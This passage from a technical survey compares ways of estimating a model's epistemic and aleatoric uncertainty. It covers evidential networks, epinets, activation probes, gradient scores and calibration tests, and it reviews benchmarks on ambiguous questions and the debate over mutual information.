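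### Evidential networks

Evidential methods try to learn such a spread from one answer per input. The network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible answer distributions, usually a Dirichlet. With two answers, the Dirichlet has two positive parameters, $a$ and $b$. The predicted chance of the first answer is $a/(a+b)$, and a larger total means more certainty about that prediction. For a coin toss, parameters of 1 and 1 predict a 50% chance of heads, as do 1,000 and 1,000, but the first pair makes every bias of the coin equally plausible, while the second means that the coin is almost certainly close to fair.

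Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show that the usual training losses do not reward an honest spread. One common loss is the average of the ordinary loss over the predicted distribution $Q$. The negative logarithm is convex, so by Jensen's inequality

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[-\log\theta(y)]\ \ge\ -\log\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[\theta(y)]$$

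where $\theta(y)$ is the probability of the observed answer. The right side is the loss from putting all of $Q$ on its mean. When every bias is equally plausible, the left side is 1.44 bits whether the coin lands heads or tails. Claiming that the coin is certainly fair gives a loss of only 1 bit. Training therefore favours complete certainty, even after very few tosses.

Developers counter this by adding $\lambda$ times a penalty for moving $Q$ away from uniform. Bengs and colleagues simulated the result for a fair coin. The table gives the entropy of the best $Q$, computed over 1,000 ranges of bias and averaged over ten runs. Zero means certainty about the bias, and the maximum is 9.97 bits.

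| $\lambda$ | After 10 tosses | After 1,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

With the larger penalties, uncertainty falls as data accumulate. But after ten tosses it can be zero or almost the maximum, depending on a number the developer chooses. The entropies were similar for a coin that lands heads only 5% of the time.

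Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, ask whether a better loss could solve the problem. They conclude that there seems to be none, although the conditions of their theorem do not cover every possible loss. Their definitions point to a simpler argument. Suppose a forecaster's real belief is $Q$, the forecaster reports $R$, and the loss $L(R,y)$ depends on a single outcome $y$. The expected loss is

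$$\sum_y L(R,y)\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[\theta(y)]$$

The expected loss depends on $Q$ only through its mean. A forecaster who is certain that a coin is fair and one who thinks it is equally likely to be 99% or 1% heads therefore have the same expected loss for every possible report, so no loss of this kind can make each forecaster's own belief the unique best report. A loss that depends on two flips of the same coin can do so, because the expected loss then also depends on the average of $\theta(y)^2$, and hence on the variance.

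Bengs and colleagues argue that learning about one's own ignorance must be Bayesian and requires a prior. Their claim concerns uncertainty about one fixed probability after limited data. Pair training instead estimates how much the true probabilities vary among inputs that the network treats alike, so it is not a counterexample. A network trained on pairs from only a few coins can get both the average and the variance wrong, and the pairs alone do not reveal these errors.

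### A small network that adds uncertainty

Epistemic neural networks, the approach of Osband and colleagues, include a prior. Besides the input $x$, the network receives a random vector $z$, called the epistemic index, which works like a label for an ensemble member. Different values of $z$ can give different predictions from the same weights. To predict two outcomes, the network uses the same $z$ for both and then averages over $z$:

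$$p(y_1,y_2)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\,p(y_1\mid x_1,z)\;p(y_2\mid x_2,z)\,\big]$$

If half the values of $z$ give a coin a 99% chance of heads and the other half give it a 1% chance, the result is the last column of the two-toss table. If $z$ does not affect the chance of heads, the result is the fair column.

The epinet, one version of this idea, is a small network attached to an ordinary main network. It takes $z$ and some of the main network's internal activations as input, and adds its output to the main network's logits. The main network runs once per input, and only the epinet runs again for each value of $z$. Bayesian adapters, by contrast, need a full run of the language model for every draw.

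The epinet trains on single answers, so its disagreement must come from something other than the data. The epinet includes a fixed random network, called the prior network, whose output changes with $z$. A trainable part learns to cancel these changes where they make predictions worse on the training data. Where data are scarce, training does not force this cancellation, so the predictions still vary with $z$. Osband and colleagues prove that for a linear model with Gaussian noise, a version of this procedure approaches exact Bayesian inference as $z$ gets longer. For other networks, the spread of predictions depends on the design and scale of the prior network, which they consider essential for good performance.

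On ImageNet, attaching an epinet to a pretrained ResNet with frozen weights hardly changed the network's accuracy. But the epinet's joint predictions had a much lower loss than those of the largest ensemble tested, which had 100 separately trained ResNet-50 networks. The epinet achieved this with fewer parameters than two members of that ensemble. It also outperformed a 100-member ensemble on synthetic classification problems.

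ImageNet is a weak test of whether the epinet can separate ignorance from chance, because nearly all the uncertainty about its labels is epistemic. Osband and colleagues note that identical images almost always have the same label. On CIFAR-10H, where people disagreed about some images, the epinet predicted an error of 0.015 when the actual error was 0.071. The epinet's success on ImageNet shows that one network can replace a large ensemble for joint prediction, but it doesn't show that the epinet's spread is the right size on ambiguous questions.

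### Activations and gradients

A network's internal activations can contain information that is missing from its output. In an example from Liang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct reached the same wrong result in every sampled answer to a maths question, so semantic entropy was low. But its hidden state, a list of internal activations, lay near a direction associated with uncertainty.

A probe tries to make use of such information. In its simplest form, it multiplies the hidden state $h$ by fitted weights $a$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the result to a probability:

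$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\cdot h+b)}}$$

Fitting $a$ and $b$ requires a set of questions whose answers someone has marked right or wrong. Once fitted, the probe needs only one run of the model. It can in principle separate a confident error from an equally confident right answer, which no score computed from $p$ can do, but only if the two produce different patterns in the activations. A false claim that the model learned from many consistent passages may produce the same patterns as a true one. A probe trained on these labels also predicts errors without identifying their cause.

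Gradients offer another way to look inside a single network. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, estimate epistemic uncertainty from how strongly the probability of an answer responds to small changes in the weights $w$:

$$\mathrm{Var}_w[p(y\mid x,w)]\approx\lVert\nabla_w\,p(y\mid x,w)\rVert^2$$

This approximates the variance from adding independent noise of the same size to every weight. The posterior has more variance in some directions than in others, but computing it is impractical for a language model. The noise also stays the same size however much training data there is, like the spread from a fixed dropout rate.

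The formula tends to assign low variance to confident errors. If a model chooses between two answers and $s$ is the difference between their logits, the gradient of the probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of $s$. For the same gradient of $s$, the estimated variance is therefore about 640 times smaller at a probability of 99% than at 50%, whether the favoured answer is right or wrong.

Grünefeld and colleagues tested the estimate on written reasoning from five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. At each token, they calculated the gradient score and two measures of aleatoric uncertainty, entropy and $p(1-p)$, each for both the next token and the eventual answer. They summarised how these six quantities changed over the response and trained a classifier on the summaries to predict whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 on GSM8K and from 0.52 to 0.80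 on ProntoQA, a set of logic problems. With Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.80 after 300 tokens, early enough to stop some faulty responses before they finish.

Each classifier learned from answers labeled right or wrong for one model and one dataset, so it had outside information that the uncertainty scores alone do not provide. Much of the classifiers' success also came from token probabilities. Classifiers that used only entropy or only $p(1-p)$ reached an AUROC of up to 0.78, and those that used only the gradient score did slightly worse.

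## Choosing an uncertainty estimate and testing it

Probes and gradient scores need a model's activations or weights, which companies that sell access to a model usually keep private. A user's level of access therefore narrows the choice of method before accuracy does. Some users see only answers, some also see token probabilities, some have the weights and can fine-tune them, and a few control the training.

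### The choice by access and cost

The table gives compute in training runs and forward passes. A forward pass computes the network's output once. A multiple-choice answer takes one pass, while a written answer takes about one per token, so ten samples of 100 tokens each take about 1,000 passes. $M$ is the number of ensemble members.

| Access | Method | Extra training | Cost per question | Ignorance it still misses |
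|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Repeated sampling, with answers grouped by meaning | None | Ten or more answers, plus the grouping | Confident errors, and ignorance that looks like ambiguity |
| Answers only | Comparing several developers' models | None | One or more answers from each model | Errors that the models share |
| Token probabilities | Entropy with temperature scaling | None, but one number fitted on labelled questions | One pass for a one-token answer, several sampled answers for free text | Confident errors, and ignorance that looks like ambiguity |
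| Token probabilities | Iterative prompting | None | Several answers, each scored under several prompts | Errors that stay the same whatever the prompt contains |
| Weights | Probe on activations | A small classifier, fitted to marked answers | One pass over the prompt | Errors with the same activations as right answers |
| Weights | Dropout or added noise | None, or one fine-tuning run with dropout | About ten passes or answers | Errors that survive small changes to one model |
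| Weights | Bayesian adapter | One fine-tuning run | About ten passes | Errors in the pretrained weights |
| Weights | Fine-tuned copies | $M$ fine-tuning runs | $M$ passes | Errors in the pretrained weights or the shared labels |
| Training | Deep ensemble | $M$ full training runs | $M$ passes | Errors from shared data or design |
| Training | Pair training | One run, with two real answers per question | Two predictions | Errors shared by the people who supplied the answers |
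| Training | Epinet | One small added network | One pass of the main network and many of the small one | Errors that the training data teach consistently |

An uncertainty estimate that requires more access to a model is not always more informative. Comparing a model's answers with those of another developer's model requires no access to weights, but it may reveal a pretraining error that sampling a thousand adapters for the first model can miss.

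Researchers are also trying to reduce the compute needed to estimate uncertainty in large models. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) uses draft models, which are small models originally meant to make a large one more efficient, in place of plausible alternatives to the large model. Draft models need much less compute than copies of the large model, but they approximate its predictions, so they are likely to repeat its confident errors.

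The choice also depends on what happens to doubtful answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent cannot use one combined score to decide whether to ask for clarification or look up a missing fact. If every doubtful answer goes to a human reviewer, a combined score may be enough.

### Why good calibration is a weak test

Developers often judge an uncertainty estimate by its calibration error, but temperature scaling can reduce this error without adding knowledge. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that dividing every logit by the same number never changes the order of the possible answers, so accuracy stays the same.

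Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions, gives every answer 95% confidence and gets 70 right. Its confidence is 25 points too high. Dividing the logits by about 3.5 lowers every confidence to 70%, and the calibration error drops to zero. The model still gives the same 30 wrong answers, and it is as confident in them as in the right ones.

*Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) exposes this by measuring the error separately for right answers, which should have 100% confidence, and wrong ones, which should have 0%. In the example, the new temperature increases the error for right answers from 5 to 30 points and reduces it for wrong answers from 95 to 70, so the average of the two stays at 50. The paper also found that in question-answering models, the usual calibration error changed drastically with temperature, while a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight stayed constant.

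When every question has two options, temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of questions by confidence unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same. With more options the ranking can shift, but rescaling adds no new information to the logits. The near tie between temperature scaling and Bayesian adapters in the benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about whether the adapters detect ignorance.

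Matta and colleagues propose a different kind of check, which tests whether a model's confidence levels are consistent with one another. For example, saying where a film's director was born takes two steps: identifying the director and knowing their birthplace. A correct answer requires the second step, so confidence in the full question should never exceed confidence in the birthplace when the prompt names the director. They tested a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, using agreement among 16 samples as its confidence. On 31% of two-step questions, confidence was higher for the full question than for its second step.

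Some of these reversals may be noise, since 16 samples measure agreement only roughly. But changes to the model or prompt that reduced calibration error did not make the model's confidence more coherent, so the two tests measure different things. A score can also pass the consistency check just because it hardly varies. One score that was almost always close to 100% broke the rule on only 4.9% of questions.

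### Adding relevant data

An estimate of ignorance should fall when the model learns something relevant. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* builds its definition of reducible uncertainty on this idea. If $p_n$ is a model's prediction after $n$ training examples, the expected reduction from $m$ more is

$$H[p_n]-\mathbb{E}\big[H[p_{n+m}]\big]$$

The average is over the new examples the model might receive. A developer can retrain on more data, measure how far the entropy falls on each question, and check whether the original estimate was highest on the questions where entropy fell most.

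*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) reported an early version of this test. Its epistemic estimate decreased as the training set grew, while its aleatoric estimate stayed roughly constant.

A falling estimate is not sufficient evidence, however, because total uncertainty can fall too. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on 1% to 100% of the data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty. To control for changes in total uncertainty, they separately randomised the labels of 0% to 100% of the training examples, which should mainly change aleatoric uncertainty. A good epistemic estimate changes with the amount of data but not with the label noise.

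Both experiments used two sets of images, a table of wine measurements and a set of brain recordings, with four ways of sampling the weights. Mutual information fell as the data grew, most reliably in deep ensembles, and changed little with label noise. The aleatoric estimate was less reliable, because it usually rose with more data when it should have stayed constant. A method in which the network predicts a variance for its own logits did worse. Its epistemic estimate rose with label noise, so a developer could mistake noisy labels for missing knowledge.

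Wimmer and colleagues ran a similar test on photographs and handwritten digits. In three of four cases, the aleatoric estimate fell as the dataset grew. Training time may explain the opposite results. De Jong's group trained for more passes on smaller datasets to prevent underfitting, and a network that has memorised a few examples tends to make low-entropy predictions.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates were highly correlated and concluded, more pessimistically, that the usual formulas do not separate them. De Jong and colleagues reply that correlation alone does not show this. If many images are both blurry and unfamiliar, accurate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty will rise together. Their own test avoids the problem by changing one kind of uncertainty at a time.

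They also found that fine-tuned models behave differently from models trained from scratch. Anyone planning to use adapters should therefore repeat the test on them, for example by training on 10%, 50% and 100% of the fine-tuning data.

The added data must be relevant to the prediction being tested. Young shows that part of the mutual information can survive unlimited data of the same kind. For example, all the training examples for the two-weight model used earlier to explain deep ensembles have $x_1=x_2$, so after a million more of them the ensemble members would still disagree just as much about an input with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$. One noise-free example in which the inputs differ would resolve the disagreement. An estimate that does not fall may therefore mean that the developer collected the wrong data.

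### Unfamiliar inputs and new labels

An estimate of ignorance should also rise on inputs unlike the training data. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them near-squares and irregular polygons. The near-squares should raise aleatoric uncertainty because they lie between the two classes, while the polygons should raise epistemic uncertainty because they belong to neither.

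They compared a deep ensemble with a Laplace approximation, the technique that Laplace-LoRA applies to adapters. Both became more uncertain about the polygons, but the Laplace approximation assigned almost all of the increase to epistemic uncertainty, while the ensemble raised both the epistemic and aleatoric parts. The Laplace approximation's total was also about five times as high. On near-squares, the ensemble behaved roughly as expected, but the Laplace approximation again classed most of the uncertainty as epistemic. The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depended heavily on the method, even for the same images.

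A higher average score on unfamiliar inputs proves little if the score also rises on familiar ones, as it does at a higher temperature. It is fairer to set each score's threshold so that it flags, say, 5% of familiar inputs, and then count how many unfamiliar inputs it flags. The comparison should include the entropy of a single model's predictions, which takes almost no extra computation.

Using an uncertainty score to choose which examples to label tests whether the score can direct learning. For a fair comparison, each score must select from the same pool, with the same model and the same number of labels, and random selection must be included as a baseline. Random selection can be hard to beat; in Gleave and Irving's work on reward models, choosing examples by disagreement did no better.

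### Errors among answers that agree

For someone deciding which answers to trust, the most direct test of another uncertainty estimate is whether it catches errors that repeated sampling misses. The user collects questions with known answers, keeps those on which all the samples agree, and checks whether the estimate identifies the wrong answers among them.

Suppose a model's samples agree on 500 questions, and 60 of the answers are wrong. The user then consults another developer's model and flags the 100 answers on which the two models differ most.

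| | Wrong | Right | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 380 | 400 | 5% |
| All | 60 | 440 | 500 | 12% |

Removing the flagged answers lowers the error rate from 12% to 5%. Flagging 100 answers at random would catch about 12 errors and leave the rate at 12%. But 60 correct answers also go to review, and 20 errors go unflagged. A reviewer checks 2.5 flagged answers for each error found, compared with more than eight with random selection.

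Agreement gives all 500 of these answers the same score, so it cannot rank them. Its AUROC among them is therefore 0.5, while the flag's is 0.77. This difference can be hard to see in an AUROC computed over all questions, because that figure also includes errors that can already be detected from disagreement among the samples.

The threshold should come from a separate set of questions, because choosing it on the same 500 would make the result look better than it is. Sample size also limits precision. With 20 errors among 400 answers, the 95% margin of error around the 5% rate is about two percentage points. Hamidieh and colleagues found a large gap between right and wrong answers among their most consistent answers, which suggests that comparing models can pass this kind of test.

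### Questions with known answer distributions

Most question-answering benchmarks accept only one answer, so they do not test uncertainty scores on questions with several right answers. Tomov and colleagues built such a test from MAQA and AmbigQA, two existing sets of these questions. The sets listed the right answers but not how probable each should be.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to reword each question so that it asked for only one answer. For example, a question about the essential components of the fire triangle became a request for one component. The same model picked out a keyword. The researchers then searched about 65 million short passages from English Wikipedia for those containing both the keyword and one of the right answers. Another language model, Gemma 3 12B, checked whether each passage stated the fact.

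Tomov and colleagues used the share of passages supporting each answer as its true probability. For the fire triangle, 31 passages supported heat, 32 fuel and 25 oxygen, which gives probabilities of about 35%, 36% and 28% and an entropy of 1.58 bits. After dropping questions with an unsupported answer, they had 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. For each question, they drew 30 answers, grouped them by meaning and calculated the model's error as the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's distribution. They then measured how often a score correctly ranked two questions by the model's error, where 0.5 again means guessing.

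The table gives the range of results across the six models. TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer, is the comparison. "Relevance-weighted similarity" compares sampled answers while giving less weight to irrelevant words. The ensemble consisted of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, so it has only two results per dataset, one for the base versions and one for the instruction-tuned ones.

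| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Relevance-weighted similarity | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
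| Mutual information of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Most scores worked well on TriviaQA but only slightly better than guessing on the ambiguous questions. Mutual information had one of the best results on TriviaQA but fell to 0.50 or 0.51 on MAQA. Iterative prompting worked no better than the rest, although it was designed for questions with several answers. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores ranked errors in the wrong order, because a model that had learned the real variety of answers had high entropy and little error.

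The contrast grew with model size. From the 1-billion to the 27-billion version of Gemma 3, the result for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model's answers vary mainly when it lacks the right answer, so entropy is still informative, while a large model's answers may vary because it has learned several correct ones.

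Instruction-tuned models had zero entropy on most of the ambiguous questions, and their average error was higher than that of the base models.

Replacing the Wikipedia counts with counts from RedPajama or the Pile, two other large text collections, gave similar scores, and allowing for uncertainty in the counts made the scores worse. The results depended more on how success was measured. When the task was only to detect errors above 1 bit, semantic entropy for Gemma 3 12B had an AUROC of 0.56 on MAQA but 0.75 on AmbigQA. Tomov and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the many AmbigQA questions with almost no ambiguity.

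The definition of truth is also open to question. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a language model with unlimited data would reproduce the frequencies in Wikipedia. A user who wants one component of the fire triangle also doesn't need the model to name all three equally often. The experiment shows that the scores fail to track the distance from a reference distribution, but matching that distribution is a stricter standard than giving an acceptable answer. The probe results on MAQA are weaker evidence than the others, because 468 questions are few for both training and testing a probe.

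Knowing whether a question is ambiguous may help predict a model's errors. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) trained error predictors on uncertainty scores with and without a signal of ambiguity. The signal improved predictions for every model, score and dataset tested, although some predictors needed training questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or not. Asking the model how confident it is may also help. In *Why Don't You Know?*, some models' stated confidence revealed underspecified questions better than token probabilities or agreement did.

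### The dispute over mutual information

Tomov and colleagues also explain why an ensemble can fail on ambiguous questions. They prove (Proposition 3.4) that however much the members disagree, their averaged prediction could have no error. The average $\bar p$ is itself a distribution over answers, so the true distribution $p^*$ could be equal to it, and then $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,\bar p)=0$.

Suppose three models each name a different component of the fire triangle with certainty. Their mutual information is $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits, the maximum for three answers. The averaged prediction is exactly right if the components are equally good answers, but it would have an error of 1.58 bits if the question had only one right answer.

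In the case with no error, each model is still wrong about the distribution because it assigns zero probability to two good answers. Mutual information is the members' average KL divergence from $\bar p$, which here equals the true distribution, so it correctly measures their individual errors. Averaging cancels these errors but does not reduce the mutual information.

The problem does not arise when only one answer can be right. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so a high value implies high entropy. Tomov and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 then gives a lower bound on the error. Low mutual information does not guarantee a small error, since all the members may be confidently wrong.

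Wimmer and colleagues object to mutual information even as a measure of ignorance. They argue that such a measure should be highest when every possibility is equally plausible, and should not change when a belief shifts but keeps the same spread. Mutual information meets neither condition. If a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 30% to 70%, the mutual information is 0.04 bits, but for the equally wide range of 60% to 100%, it is 0.07 bits.

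They also question adding epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to get a total. They argue that total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before any data arrive. If the two are measured on the same scale, this leaves no room for aleatoric uncertainty, even if the coin is truly random. The standard formula avoids this only by counting part of the initial ignorance as aleatoric. When every bias is equally plausible, it counts 0.72 of the 1 bit of total uncertainty this way, although nobody yet knows whether the coin is random at all.

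Kirsch defends mutual information as a measure of how much more data could reduce uncertainty about a prediction. Researchers who design experiments call this quantity expected information gain. $I(y;w)$ measures both how much we would learn about the answer from knowing the right weights and how much we would learn about the weights from knowing the answer. On this reading, 0.28 bits is a sensible value for a coin of unknown bias, because one toss reveals little about the bias. If the coin has either two heads or two tails, one toss shows which, and the mutual information is 1 bit.

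This defence answers Wimmer and colleagues' examples by interpreting mutual information more narrowly, as a forecast of what could be learned rather than a measure of total ignorance or of the present answer's error. Proposition 3.4 is then no objection, because a prediction can be right by luck or by averaging while the members that produced it still have much to learn.

Even as a forecast of the eventual fall in entropy, mutual information can be poor. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested it on two simple models that allowed exact Bayesian updating and were certain to find the truth given unlimited data. With few observations, it was often far from the actual fall, because the models simulated future data badly. It was a better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters.

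That may explain a puzzling result from their active learning experiments. Entropy tended to be the better estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall, yet choosing examples by mutual information led to better predictions. Active learning adds a few labels at a time, so the short-term gain matters more.

The forecast also assumes that one of the plausible models is right. In the fire-triangle example, if an annotator is asked for one component and writes "oxygen", that label would rule out the two members that named heat and fuel. A Bayesian update would put all the probability on oxygen. This would remove all 1.58 bits of disagreement, as forecast, but the prediction, which was exactly right before the update, would become badly wrong.
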